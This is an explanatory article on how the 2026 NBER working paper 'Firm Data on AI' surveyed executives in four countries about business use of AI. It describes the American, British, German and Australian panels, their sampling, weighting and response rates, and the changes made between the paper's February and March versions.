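# How the 2026 NBER survey of executives on AI was designed and fielded

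## What the survey is and who ran it

*Firm Data on AI* is a 2026 study of how businesses use artificial intelligence and how their executives think it has affected jobs and productivity so far and will affect them in the future. Thirteen economists released it in February 2026 and revised it in March. Their data come from executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, who answered between November 2025 and January 2026. Some journalists call it "the NBER survey" because the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published the study. The name is misleading, because three central banks and an Australian university questioned the executives, adding the questions to surveys they were already running.

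Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, report that 69% of firms use some form of AI. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed use it themselves, but the average across all executives is only 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten report that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%, over the next three years.

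### What kind of publication it is

Economists circulate working papers before a journal has accepted them so that colleagues can criticise the work early. This study is number 34836 in the NBER's working paper series, one of the best known. Neither referees nor the NBER's board of directors, which reviews the bureau's official publications, had vetted the paper when the NBER issued it. The lack of review doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it left the authors free to reword their claims quickly, which they did within a month.

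*Firm Data on AI* is also a numbered paper in three other series, from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. The versions have identical figures because they report the same study. The Chicago catalogue lists the authors alphabetically, so the paper can also appear as Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026).

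### Who did the work

The four surveys behind the study are business panels, which are standing groups of firms that have agreed to answer questionnaires regularly, usually every month or quarter. Researchers can add a few questions to the next edition without recruiting respondents from scratch, as they would for a one-off survey. They can also compare what an executive predicted last year with what then happened at the same firm. However, firms that join and keep answering may differ from firms that refuse or drop out.

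The oldest of the four panels dates from 2014 and the newest from 2024. The table lists the institution that fielded each panel and the thirteen authors' affiliations as given in the March text.

| Institution | Authors | Panel it fielded |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | Kevin Foster, Aaron Jalca, Brent Meyer, Michael Navarrete | Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), United States |
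| Bank of England | Ivan Yotzov, Philip Bunn | Decision Maker Panel (DMP), United Kingdom |
| Deutsche Bundesbank | Pawel Smietanka | Bundesbank Online Panel – Firms (BOP-F), Germany |
| Macquarie University | Ben Zhe Wang | Business Outlook Scenarios Survey (BOSS), Australia |
| Stanford University | Nicholas Bloom, Steven Davis | None |
| Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM) | Jose Maria Barrero | None |
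| King's College London | Paul Mizen | None |
| University of Nottingham | Gregory Thwaites | None, though a Nottingham team telephones firms to recruit them for the DMP |

The five authors in the bottom half of the table know these surveys well. Barrero, Bloom and Davis helped to write the standard 2022 article on the SBU, and Bloom, Mizen and Thwaites helped to write the 2024 user's guide to the DMP. So when the paper's authors vouch for the quality of the American and British data, they are vouching for surveys that several of them have worked on for years.

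Funding came from the Economic and Social Research Council (Britain's public funder of social science), the Smith Richardson Foundation (a private American foundation) and Stanford Impact Labs. The authors thank all three but don't say which grant paid for what. They say the views are their own and not those of the Atlanta Fed, the wider Federal Reserve System, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank or the NBER. So it would also be wrong to write "the Bank of England found", even though the Bank fielded the British survey and holds the copyright on the paper.

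### How other people credit it

The firms in each country came from a different panel with its own way of finding them, but most published credits for the survey leave someone out. In ITPro's *CEOs aren't seeing any AI productivity gains*, the journalist Nicole Kobie mistakenly described a "massive survey by" the NBER. The Week's *Is AI really enabling productivity gains?* has the same mistake, with 6,000 executives "surveyed by" the bureau. Readers of either article would think one organisation ran one survey by one method. Fortune (2026) was more careful in February. It correctly reported that the NBER published the study and that the executives responded to "various business outlook surveys", but did not say who ran those surveys.

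Other writers credit the Atlanta Fed alone. Mark Ma, who researches how technology changes business, called the paper an "Atlanta Federal Reserve study" in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (August 2026) and linked to the NBER's copy. The credit is partly justified, because four of the authors work at the Atlanta Fed and the bank issued the paper in its own series. But the Atlanta Fed's panel collects about 1,000 responses a month, roughly a sixth of the four-country total, so crediting the bank alone could easily lead readers to think the finding is purely American.

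"The Atlanta Fed study of executives and AI" is also ambiguous, because it could mean either of two papers. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), also studies corporate executives, and the Atlanta Fed issued it on March 25, one day after *Firm Data on AI*. Brent Meyer is an author of both. Their results sound quite different, though. The abstract of the later paper, which draws on nearly 750 executives, reports labour productivity gains that are likely to strengthen in 2026.

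Shortened author lists can hide some of the institutions behind the survey. The paper by Yotzov and colleagues lists its authors alphabetically after Yotzov, and a notice on the research blog beSpacific stops after the eighth name, between Meyer and Mizen. The eight authors it names all work at the Bank of England, ITAM, Stanford or the Atlanta Fed. Anyone who credits the study to those four institutions leaves out King's College London, Nottingham, the Bundesbank and Macquarie. The last two omissions are more serious, because the Bundesbank's panel supplied about 2,500 firms and Macquarie's supplied 602, together more than half of the sample.

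In their own slides for a March talk at the San Francisco Fed, *The Impact of AI on Productivity*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) list seven institutions on the title page but mistakenly omit ITAM. On a later slide, they credit the data collection to "Team Central Banks", which leaves out Macquarie.

AI News (2026) gave full credits on February 20, listing the NBER as publisher and all four fielding teams as producers. The NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary from May, also names the four teams. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* quotes that passage but gets the NBER's name slightly wrong.

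### The gap the authors wanted to fill

Before this study, estimates of how many firms use AI varied widely. In the February text, Yotzov and colleagues cited figures of 88% from the consultancy McKinsey and around 9% from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). They attributed much of the difference to who answers the surveys. People who take paid internet surveys may not really be executives, and the people who fill in the Census survey typically aren't, so they may not know what their firm does with AI. They concluded that nobody had yet asked senior executives in several countries about their firms' AI use in one large, representative and well-run survey, and set out to do so.

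The comparison slightly overstates their case because McKinsey's figure is for 2025 and the Census figure is for early 2024. They note that the Census figure had reached 18% by December 2025, which still leaves a large difference.

### Frames, strata and weights

Three more terms from survey research come up constantly in what follows.

A sampling frame is the list from which a survey draws the firms it invites, such as an official business register or a commercial database. A firm missing from the list cannot end up in the survey. This matters particularly for the employment forecast. Yotzov and colleagues convert the expected 0.7% cut into about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028 across the four countries, but they point out that their frames exclude new firms and firms that do not exist yet. The total therefore leaves out any jobs that AI creates at those firms.

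In a stratified sample, researchers divide firms into groups, or strata, such as size bands or industries, and draw from each group separately. In an imaginary economy of 950 small firms, 40 medium-sized firms and 10 large ones, a purely random draw of 100 firms would include one large firm on average, and none about a third of the time. A researcher who cares about large firms can instead draw 60 small firms, 30 medium-sized ones and all 10 large ones. Every group is then in the sample, but large firms make up 10% of it, compared with 1% of all firms in the economy.

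Researchers correct that by giving each answer a weight, which is the number of times it counts in an average. In the imaginary economy, each small firm in the sample represents nearly 16 firms and each large one represents only itself, so weights of about 16 and 1 would restore the true mix of firms.

Weighting can also change what an average measures. Suppose nine firms have 10 workers each, a tenth has 910, and only the tenth uses AI. If every firm counts equally, 10% of firms use AI. If each firm counts in proportion to its employment, the figure is 91%. Employment in real economies is also concentrated in large firms. According to Federal Reserve tables cited by TechInformed, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but 56.2% of employment. Yotzov and colleagues weight the American, British and German answers by employment but not the Australian ones, so "78% of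 US firms use AI" means that the firms using AI employ 78% of workers.

### What changed between February and March

The difference most likely to confuse readers is in the abstract. In February the authors wrote that "over 80%" of firms reported no impact on either employment or productivity, and in March they changed this to "nine-in-ten". The country figures are identical in the two versions, so the change doesn't reflect new data. The share of firms reporting no effect on employment is 95% in Germany, 89% in the United States and the United Kingdom, and 81% in Australia. For productivity it is 91% in the United States and Germany, 89% in the United Kingdom and 79% in Australia. Across all four countries, more than 90% report no effect on employment and 89% report none on productivity.

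Both "over 80%" and "nine-in-ten" can be true of those numbers. The February wording, "over 80%", may refer to firms that reported no effect on either employment or productivity. If 90% saw no effect on employment and 89% saw none on productivity, then at most 21% saw an effect on at least one of them. The share that saw no effect on either is therefore between 79% and 89%, and "over 80%" falls within that range. "Nine-in-ten" describes each question separately. This is a reconstruction, because the authors give no reason for the switch, but it requires no change in the data.

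Both numbers have appeared in the press. The article in The Week says "more than 80%", while Fortune reported "nearly 90%" as early as February, presumably from the body of the paper. The older abstract also remained in use after the revision. The Atlanta Fed used it when it issued the paper by Yotzov and colleagues on March 24, and a listing on the San Francisco Fed's website still carried it in July.

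The authors also changed how they justified the study. In February they presented it mainly as a way to fix poor data on AI use. The March introduction emphasizes prediction much more. The authors argue that nobody knows enough to forecast AI's effects across the whole economy, but executives know their own parts of it, so researchers can ask them and add up the answers. The February text also describes four research teams fielding the questions, while in March the authors write that "we fielded" them, working with those teams.

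In the February abstract, Yotzov and colleagues promised "the first representative international data on firm-level AI use", from "stratified firm samples". In the introduction, they listed stratification among the study's contributions, as a reason to think its samples more representative than others. The March abstract omits the claim to be first and the words "representative" and "stratified". In the March introduction, they still claim a representative sample, but they base the claim on the long relationships between central banks and executives, and on the executives' wish to maintain them. They also softened their description of the American panel, from "a representative sample" of firms to one that "aims to cover a broadly representative sample". Stratification is a procedure that an outsider can check, whereas a good relationship with a central bank helps explain why executives answer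 but tells an outsider little about which firms were invited.

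## How firms were found in the United States and the United Kingdom

The Atlanta Fed's American panel and the Bank of England's British panel recruit in much the same way, and Nicholas Bloom helped to design both. Staff pick a firm at random, telephone it, ask for the finance director and sign that person up for a short monthly online questionnaire. Neither bank pays respondents. The main difference is the source of the names. The Atlanta Fed buys contact details from commercial data suppliers, and the Bank of England uses a database of company accounts.

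### The American list

The Atlanta Fed has to buy lists of American businesses, though ideally it would draw its firms from a census. Guynn (2024), the bank's survey manager, wrote in *Constructing a representative sample frame using commercial data providers* that commercial databases are expensive, incomplete and often out of date, and that they over-represent larger and older firms.

The bank bought contacts from Dun & Bradstreet until 2021, at about a dollar each, then from the cheaper Data Axle, and since 2023 from ZoomInfo. More than 40% of the Data Axle contacts were bad. Recruiters had trouble getting past whoever answered the phone, they put in less effort, and the number of survey responses stopped growing. ZoomInfo's records include mobile numbers and direct email addresses, and by 2024 the SBU's monthly responses had risen by 80% in twelve months, to more than 900. If so many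 executives joined or came back after the switch, a large share of those who answered the AI questions in November 2025 probably came from ZoomInfo's lists. Much of the published detail about SBU recruitment describes the Dun & Bradstreet years.

According to the Atlanta Fed's *Survey of Business Uncertainty* page, the US sample covers every region and every industry except agriculture and government, with no minimum firm size.

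When the bank orders a list, it specifies how many contacts it wants for each combination of industry and firm size. Guynn showed an order for 30,000 contacts, divided into 168 cells by 14 industry groups and 12 size bands. The number in each cell follows that cell's share of gross domestic product (GDP). The largest cell, real estate firms with fewer than ten employees, has 880 contacts. The smallest, educational firms with 5,000 or more employees, has 13.

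Because the contacts were selected based on GDP, large firms are overrepresented. Firms with 300 or more employees account for 37% of the contacts but fewer than 1% of American firms. Firms with fewer than ten employees account for 10% of the contacts. Selecting contacts this way is sensible for a central bank that wants to follow the whole economy.

### Joining and leaving the SBU

*Survey of Business Uncertainty Methodology* (Altig, Barrero and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of the next steps. Within each industry, the bank chose firms at random from the list. Staff then looked for a senior finance executive at each firm, such as the chief financial officer (CFO) or controller. If they found none, as often happens at small firms, they tried the chief executive or another senior manager.

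A recruiter then calls to confirm that the person holds the job and works at the company. Guynn reported that recruiters now also email people they have never spoken to, partly because an email exchange helps verify who someone is.

Between June 2014 and June 2018, about 42 of every 100 people the recruiters reached agreed to join. Only 62% of those who joined ever answered a questionnaire, which leaves 26 of the original 100. Altig and colleagues also tracked people who were already members in October 2017 and found that 39% answered at least four times over the following year. Applied to the 42 who joined, that rate gives about 16 regular or semi-regular respondents for every 100 people reached, though this is only a rough guide because it mixes two periods. The share of all listed firms that end up in the data must be lower, because many had a wrong number on the list or never picked up.

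New members receive an email with a personal link on the Monday of the second full week of each month. They have two weeks to respond, and the bank sends up to three reminders. The questionnaire takes about five minutes. To keep it that short, the bank rotates the subjects. In 2018 it had about 1,200 members, randomly assigned to two groups. One group answered questions on sales and employment in even months and on investment and costs in odd months, and the other did the reverse. Altig and colleagues planned to drop the cost questions in May 2019 and move to three groups, each asked about one subject per month. By 2026 the core questions covered only sales and employment. The bank asks special questions, such as those on AI, in addition to these.

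The bank phones panel members who miss three months in a row and removes those who have left the firm or want to stop. After the calls began in March 2018, the response rate rose for several months, largely because the panel no longer included people who were never going to answer.

Response rates in the SBU vary widely by industry. Between September 2016 and October 2018, the monthly rate was 56% in professional and business services and 50% in finance and insurance, but 28% in health care and 27% in education. Yotzov and colleagues found that in the United Kingdom 87% of professional and scientific firms and 86% of finance and insurance firms use AI, compared with 66% in health. If American industries differ in the same way, firms in the industries that use AI most are also more likely to respond, and the SBU's adoption figure will be too high unless the weights correct for the industry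 mix.

Firm size matters less, and the pattern is irregular. The rate was 32% among firms with one to four employees, 50% among those with 50 to 99, and 38% among those with 1,000 or more.

### The British list

British companies must file annual accounts with Companies House, the national company register. Bureau van Dijk, a data company, compiles them into a database called FAME, which the Bank of England uses as its sampling frame. Bunn, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Decision Maker Panel*, put the frame at about 73,000 active firms, each with at least ten employees, before an update in June 2024. Charities and other non-profit organisations are eligible and supply 8% of responses.

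The Bank started in 2016 with a narrower frame. A firm needed published accounts from at least one of the previous three years, some basic accounting data, a registered address in the United Kingdom and a phone number. It could not be a subsidiary of another UK company. The Bank also left out agriculture, mining, finance and insurance, and public administration. In 2018 it added all of these except public administration, and it later relaxed the phone number requirement. Without the 2018 change, the British figures on AI would lack one of the industries that use it most.

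The Bank selects firms at random from this frame, and the Nottingham team telephones them. The callers ask for the CFO or, failing that, the chief executive. More than 150 people have worked on the calls since 2016.

### Joining and leaving the DMP

A new British member first fills in an introductory questionnaire about the firm, including its recent sales, employment and ties to the EU. The Bank then assigns the member at random to one of three groups. Each month, one group answers questions on sales and prices, another on employment and wages, and the third on investment. The groups then swap subjects, so every firm covers all three in a quarter. Bunn and colleagues found no discernible difference in the kinds of firms the groups contained, so each month's answers on a subject come from a representative third of the panel.

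Because of the rotation, a special question that appears in only one of the three questionnaires takes three months to reach everyone. That is probably why the British answers on AI span November to January, while the American answers come only from November.

To keep members, the Nottingham team calls firms that have not responded for three months, as the Atlanta Fed does. It also calls people who joined but never completed the introductory questionnaire, people who started a survey but did not submit it, and firms whose email address has stopped working. Members receive a monthly summary of the results as an incentive to stay.

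The panel has gained around 150 new firms a month on average since it began. Since 2022 it has gained closer to 100 a month, because the Bank moved recruiters from finding new members to retaining existing ones. Monthly responses peaked at 3,200 in May 2021, averaged about 2,500 from 2022 and fell to about 2,300 in 2024.

When an executive on the Decision Maker Panel changes jobs, the firm can stay on the panel. On the panel's website, the Bank asks departing members to name their successor, then checks that the successor is willing to take over. It also invites the departing member to continue at the new employer, as long as that company is in the United Kingdom, has more than ten employees and is not already on the panel. Firms that join this way are an exception to the claim that the Bank picks its firms at random, because they enter by hiring a panel member. There are probably few of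 them compared with the 100 recruits a month.

### How many keep answering

The SBU's response rate is 43% and the DMP's is just over 20%, but these rates aren't directly comparable because the two banks count different things.

| Rate | Answers counted | Surveys in the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| SBU, 43% (2016–2018) | Complete and partial | All surveys sent, except emails that bounced |
| DMP overall, just over 20% | Complete only | All surveys sent |
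| DMP active members, 50–55% | Complete only | Surveys sent to firms that answered at least once in the past year |

Bounced emails explain very little of the gap between the American and British rates. Adding them back into Altig and colleagues' figures for each industry lowers the American rate only from 43% to 40%. The regular removal of inactive members probably explains much more. The Atlanta Fed removes people once they say they no longer want to take part, while the British overall rate still counts many firms that agreed to join years ago and have since stopped responding.

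The DMP received about 2,300 responses a month. At a response rate of just over 20%, that implies a mailing list of roughly 11,000 firms. The 50–55% rate among active firms implies that about 4,400 were active, so around six in ten firms on the list had not answered any survey in the previous year. In 2024 Guynn again gave the SBU's response rate as 43%, which suggests that the American panel grew without its members becoming less likely to respond.

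Bunn and colleagues do not report what share of the firms that the Nottingham team telephones agree to join, so there is no British figure to compare with the American 42%. The closest substitute is the number of firms that had answered at least one DMP survey by June 2024, which was 14,237, equal to about a fifth of the 73,000 in the frame. This is only a rough estimate, because the frame has changed over the years and the team may not have called every firm in it.

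The firms that stay often do so for a long time. About 3,000 have answered at least 25 surveys, and about 1,000 have answered at least 50. Their executives know the questionnaire well and have had plenty of practice at forecasting. They are also an unusual group, since most executives would not answer a central bank's survey 50 times without pay.

Bunn and colleagues checked whether this self-selection distorts the sample by comparing firms in the sampling frame that had responded with firms that never had. Larger, older and more productive firms were somewhat more likely to respond, though the researchers consider the differences small. They found no link between responding and the local vote for Brexit, which was a concern because the Bank set up the survey to study Brexit. They could not run the same check for AI use because company accounts do not record it. If executives who are curious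 about technology are also more willing to answer online surveys, these comparisons would not detect it.

### Whether the samples are stratified

In February, Yotzov and colleagues described their surveys as "stratified based on the firm population". This description is partly accurate for the American panel but hardly accurate for the British one.

The Atlanta Fed stratifies its list, but it sets each group's quota by its share of GDP rather than its share of firms. The quotas also apply only to the list, not to who picks up the phone, joins and answers. Response rates are low in health care and education, for example, so a balanced list can still produce an unbalanced panel.

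As Bunn and colleagues describe it, the DMP is a simple random sample from the whole frame, with the responses weighted afterwards. They mention 28 groups "used in creating the sample", made by splitting each of 14 industries into firms above and below 250 employees. That wording suggests stratification, but the only use they explain for the groups is in weighting, and they describe no quotas for how many firms to call in each.

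The March appendix is more accurate for Britain. In it, Yotzov and colleagues summarise recruitment as "random sampling from population of firms with 10+ employees", with a median of about 100 employees. This cannot describe the SBU, which also recruits firms with fewer than ten employees. Even for the DMP, "population" is too broad, because the Bank draws only from firms in FAME that meet its conditions. The median must refer to firms in the panel, since Bunn and colleagues report that the panel contains a larger share of big firms than the official register does. They give a lower median of 76 employees for 2017 to 2023. The SBU's median was higher, at 155 employees in responses from 2014 to 2018.

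### How the mix compares with official counts

Yotzov and colleagues compare the SBU with the 2022 Economic Census, the official count of American businesses, by the share of employment in each of 12 industries and nine regions. They describe the match as close.

The comparison covers 6,835 firms by industry and 6,995 by region. The SBU receives only about 1,000 responses a month, so these totals must include firms from many years of the panel's history. The match shows that the Atlanta Fed has recruited a reasonable cross-section of American industry over time. It is weaker evidence about the executives who answered in November 2025, after two changes of supplier and a year of very fast growth.

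For the United Kingdom, the benchmark is the Inter-Departmental Business Register, the government's list of businesses. Yotzov and colleagues average the DMP over 2017 to 2025 and again find that its mix of industries matches the benchmark. Bunn and colleagues, who made the same comparison up to 2023, found that the panel's industries were close to the register's even before weighting, but that finance and insurance firms and professional and scientific firms had slightly too much of the employment. AI use in Britain is highest in those two industries, so the unweighted answers would overstate adoption a little. The Bank's weights adjust for industry and should remove most of the error.

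London is also slightly over-represented. This may be partly because the DMP assigns each firm to the region of its headquarters, and many companies with staff across the country have their head office in London.

### Which firms are missing

The largest gap in coverage is among the smallest British businesses. The DMP covers about 4% of all private-sector employment in the United Kingdom and about 6% of employment in firms above the ten-employee threshold, which implies that roughly a third of private-sector employment is in businesses too small for the panel. Yotzov and colleagues' finding that 71% of British firms use AI does not cover those businesses.

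Including businesses with fewer than ten employees would probably lower the share of British firms using AI. Among the British firms that answered, Yotzov and colleagues found that AI use rises with size, by about 7 percentage points for every tenfold increase in employment. Nobody knows whether that trend continues below ten employees. If the smallest businesses were 10 percentage points less likely to use AI than the rest, the figure for the whole private sector would be about 68%.

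Firms just above the threshold are also scarcer in the panel than on the register, because many of them lack the accounting data that the frame requires. Weighting can compensate for a shortage of firms with 10 to 49 employees, since the panel still has plenty of them, but it can't compensate for a group with no firms in the panel. The Bank also discards answers from members that have shrunk to fewer than three employees, but these make up only 0.5% of observations.

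The American panel includes very small firms, but they are spread thinly across industries. Guynn's order has 3,031 contacts at firms with fewer than ten employees, covering 14 industries, and only 15 of those contacts are in education. At the response rates of the Dun & Bradstreet years, two or three of those 15 would answer more than occasionally.

Young firms are hard to find in both countries. A British company needs a history of accounts to qualify for the sampling frame, and American commercial lists favour established firms. Because younger firms use AI more, missing them probably makes the survey understate adoption, whereas missing small firms has the opposite effect. But the age effect is small. In the British data, adoption falls by only about one percentage point for each extra decade of a firm's age, so the missing start-ups would have to be very different from other young firms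 to offset the missing small ones.

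## How firms were found in Germany and Australia

Of the three central-bank panels, the German one best fits the authors' February description of their samples as stratified. The Bundesbank picks firms at random from a list of about a million, with each kind of firm represented in proportion to its number, and contacts them by post. Macquarie University's researchers call the Australian panel representative, but the university's web page and the AI paper give no information about where the firms' names come from or whether respondents are paid.

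The German panel has the most influence on the headline figures. The pooled average weights each country by its number of responses, so Germany has roughly two fifths of the weight in any figure for "all firms" and Australia has about a tenth.

### The German list

The Bundesbank started the BOP-F in June 2020 and hired a survey company, forsa, to collect the answers. According to the Bundesbank, each of the first four rounds involved around 10,000 firms. The survey became monthly in July 2021, after a trial year.

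Yotzov and colleagues write that the sample comes from the Business Register, and that a firm qualifies if it has an address and either more than 12,500 euros of annual turnover or at least one employee. The Bundesbank's own documents give a higher turnover threshold. Boddin, Köhler and Smietanka (2022), in *Bundesbank Online Panel*, put it at 22,000 euros, up from 17,500 in the first rounds, and the Bundesbank's (2026) catalogue entry for its data from late 2025 still lists 22,000. The discrepancy is odd because Pawel Smietanka is an author of both the data report and the AI paper. The paper's figure may be a misprint, since it differs from the old 17,500 by a single digit.

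The discrepancy hardly affects the AI results. Any firm with an employee who pays social security contributions qualifies, whatever its turnover, so only firms with no employees and a turnover between 12,500 and 22,000 euros are in doubt. These firms have almost no weight in an employment-weighted average.

Other exclusions matter more. The Bundesbank can't use about 12% of the firms in its original database because their records lack an address, an industry or figures for sales and employment. The data are also about two years old by the time of a survey, so a firm founded in 2025 could not have received the AI questions in January 2026. Firms that joined the panel in 2021 are older still, since they had to appear in data from about 2019. Like the other central banks, the Bundesbank misses the youngest firms, but it does so because its list is old, not because it requires published accounts.

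Boddin and colleagues write in their data report that they exclude firms "not classified as natural persons". Read literally, this would remove every limited company and keep only people who trade in their own name. The word "not" is probably a mistake, because Yotzov and colleagues describe the respondents as CEOs and CFOs of registered German companies. If so, the list leaves out sole traders, and the German panel includes very small companies but not all types of very small business.

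### How the Bundesbank chooses firms

Boddin and colleagues describe a sample drawn from 72 groups of firms, one for each combination of three size classes, four regions and six industry groups. Each group's share of the sample matches its share of all firms on the list. For example, if small construction firms in the south make up 2% of the list, they also make up 2% of the sample.

Until mid-2021, the Bundesbank divided the list much more finely, into 6,800 groups based on 17 industries, 16 federal states, five classes of employment and five of turnover. More than a third of the groups were empty.

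The Bundesbank gives every firm the same chance of being invited, while the Atlanta Fed uses quotas based on GDP. Most firms are small, so most of the new firms the Bundesbank invites are small too.

The exception dates from the first round, when the Bundesbank wrote to every firm on the list with more than 200 employees or more than 34 million euros of turnover. Boddin and colleagues acknowledge that this left large firms over-represented, and they provide weights to correct for it. The extra large firms are useful for a study that weights by employment, because an equal-chance draw of a few thousand German companies would include few large ones, and the weighted average would depend heavily on a handful of answers.

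Boddin and colleagues list the official industry codes that belong to each of the six industry groups, but they leave out codes 58 to 63, which cover publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and software. This may be a slip in the table, because elsewhere in the same report they refer to firms from all sectors. However, Yotzov and colleagues write "nearly all economic sectors". If the Bundesbank does leave software firms out, the German productivity forecast is probably a little too low, because Yotzov and colleagues found that executives in information and communications expect larger productivity gains from AI than most others do.

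### The letter

The American and British panels usually begin with a phone call, but the German one begins with a letter. The Bundesbank prints "for the attention of the firm's management" on every envelope so that the post room will pass it on. Boddin and colleagues describe no call to confirm who the recipient is. Instead, the bank asks for the respondent's position in the questionnaire and monitors the answers.

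Each round opens on the first business day of the month and lasts about 22 days. Firms that have not answered get a reminder halfway through. Panel members who have given an email address get a second reminder the day before the survey closes, but firms new to the survey don't.

The Bundesbank's information letter for invited firms, *Survey on economic situation and expectations of enterprises in Germany*, has a section on what an enterprise gains by taking part. There, the bank explains that participation will help it assess the economy and keep prices stable. The letter describes participation as voluntary and offers no money. Yotzov and colleagues state that American and British respondents are unpaid but don't say so outright for German ones. If the Bundesbank paid its respondents, though, it would surely mention the payment in that section.

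The German questionnaire takes 15 to 20 minutes, compared with about five for the SBU. German firms get four questionnaires a year and American firms get twelve, so the total time is similar.

### Why one month gave about 2,500 responses

The BOP-F collects 8,000 to 9,000 responses a quarter, but the AI results use only about 2,500 because the survey rotates between groups of firms. Yotzov and colleagues explain that the Bundesbank randomly assigns new firms to one of three groups and surveys one group each month. A firm that first answers in January gets its next invitations in April, July and October. The AI paper uses answers from January 2026, so it covers one of the three groups.

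The German questionnaire generally stays the same for a quarter while the firms rotate, so a random third of the panel answers every question each month. In the British panel, the topics rotate among the three groups instead.

A third of 8,000 to 9,000 is roughly 2,700 to 3,000. *The High Frequency Firm Survey "Bundesbank Online Panel – Firms"* (Boddin and Köhler, 2024) likewise reports around 3,000 firms a month. Yotzov and colleagues don't explain why the AI questions drew somewhat fewer responses. Some executives may have chosen "don't know" or given no answer. The Bundesbank also asks only a random subset of respondents some questions, to keep the survey short, though nothing indicates that it did so with the AI questions.

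Because firms are assigned to groups at random, the January firms should resemble the rest of the panel. Using only one group makes the results less precise but shouldn't bias them. In a simple random sample of 2,500 firms, a result of 91% has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. With three times as many firms, it would be about 0.6 points.

The Bundesbank may have collected more German answers to the AI questions in February and March. If it followed its usual practice, it gave the same questionnaire to the other two groups in those months. Those answers would have arrived too late for the first version of the paper, and the March revision still has only the January responses.

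### Who keeps answering in Germany

At the end of the first questionnaire, the Bundesbank asks whether the firm would like to take part again, and about 60% agree. This can't be compared with the 42% of American executives who agreed to join the SBU, because the Americans were deciding after a phone call and the Germans had already completed a survey. Nobody can tell how selective the German panel is without knowing what share of invited firms answer the first letter, which Boddin and colleagues don't give in their account of the fieldwork.

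The BOP-F depends less than the British panel on executives who enjoy surveys enough to keep answering them for years. It adds new firms every month and counts their answers immediately, so the January results include first-time respondents and some executives who will never answer again. A German firm that joined in June 2020 and answered every survey it was sent could have completed at most 24 by January 2026, whereas about 3,000 British firms had completed at least 25 by mid-2024. The German executives were therefore less practised at forecasting, but their patience with questionnaires was probably closer to that of ordinary executives.

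### The Australian panel

The BOSS is the youngest of the four surveys. Wang (2025), in *New survey shows businesses see lower inflation rate ahead in 2025*, dates its pilot to June 2024 and called the survey "just-launched" in February 2025. Its sales and employment series start in January 2025, according to a table in a later version of *Production function estimation using subjective expectations data* (2024).

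The Australian panel had almost no track record in forecasting. A twelve-month forecast made in January 2025 could not be checked until January 2026, a month after the BOSS included questions about AI. By then, the American and British panels had about ten years of results.

The questions went out in the BOSS edition of December 1 to 8, 2025, and executives at 602 firms answered. Eight days seems to be normal for the BOSS, whose April 2025 edition ran for the same length of time, but it is shorter than the two weeks for the SBU and three for the BOP-F.

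Macquarie University's *Business Outlook Scenarios Survey (BOSS)* page describes a study of 500 financial decision-makers from small, medium and large businesses, and Wang calls it a monthly panel of 500 businesses. Five hundred must be the approximate number of responses, not members, because 602 firms answered in December. The response rate can't be calculated without knowing the total membership, which could be much larger. "Panel" implies that many of the same firms respond each month, but neither Wang nor the university reports how many do.

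In Public Accountant's *New survey shows business outlook is weakening and uncertainty rising* (2025), John Simon and Ben Wang of Macquarie wrote that the sample "is representative of Australian businesses". Yotzov and colleagues say the same and add that it covers all locations and industries. They don't name the list the firms come from or describe any quotas, and they don't compare the sample with official business counts, although they did so for the American and British panels. Their February claim of stratification may well be true of Australia, but readers can't check it from what they published.

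When the AI paper came out, the other three panels each had a methods article, but for the BOSS the authors could only refer readers to Macquarie's web page. A methods paper for the BOSS followed later in 2026. *Meet the BOSS* (Wang, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey's design and core questions and examines alternative ways of asking them, according to its abstract. Nicholas Bloom, one of its four authors, has now co-written the standard accounts of three of the four panels.

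### Whether Australian respondents are paid

Paying respondents can attract people who pretend to be executives. In February, Yotzov and colleagues listed the strengths of their study and wrote that "we either do not pay respondents, or in the case of Australian data" rely on checks against false answers. This suggests that the Australian respondents are paid, since otherwise they could have written that they do not pay respondents in any of the four countries.

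The March revision doesn't have that sentence. Yotzov and colleagues now state that American and British respondents are unpaid, and call this "a design feature" of the American survey. About Australia, they say only that the BOSS has "various data checks to guard against response falsification", and don't say whether respondents there are paid. Macquarie's web page and the two articles by its researchers don't mention payment either.

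The BOSS has repeatedly reported responses from about 500 businesses, collected in about a week. This pattern is consistent with payment, because commercial suppliers of survey respondents pay their members, usually a small amount per questionnaire, and deliver the number of responses that researchers order. But a small, loyal panel of volunteers could also produce steady numbers, and none of these sources names a supplier. The most likely explanation is that Macquarie buys its responses from a commercial panel with paid members, but this is an inference. *Meet the BOSS* is the obvious place to look for a definite answer.

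Australian executives were more likely than those in the other countries to report that AI had affected productivity or employment, by 8 to 14 percentage points depending on the question and the country compared. A random sample of 602 firms would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. AI may really have changed more at Australian firms, but people who hurry through a paid questionnaire, or invent answers about a firm they don't run, could also make effects look more common than they are. The Australian results are also the only unweighted ones, which could account for part of the gap.

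### How small a firm can be

Business surveys often leave out small firms, which are numerous, hard to reach and individually unimportant to the economy. NAB, one of Australia's largest banks, limits its Monthly Business Survey to privately owned firms with more than 35 employees and excludes agriculture. The DMP's minimum is ten employees. The Bundesbank, by contrast, is as likely to send a letter to a German company with one employee as to Volkswagen.

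The table compares the four panels. "Not given" means that the information is missing from both the AI paper and Macquarie's web page.

| Panel | Smallest eligible firm | First contact | Surveys a year | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBU | No minimum | Phone or email | 12 | None |
| DMP | 10 employees | Phone | 12 | None |
| BOP-F | One employee, or turnover above the threshold | Letter | 4 | None offered in the information letter |
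| BOSS | Not given | Not given | 12 | Not given |

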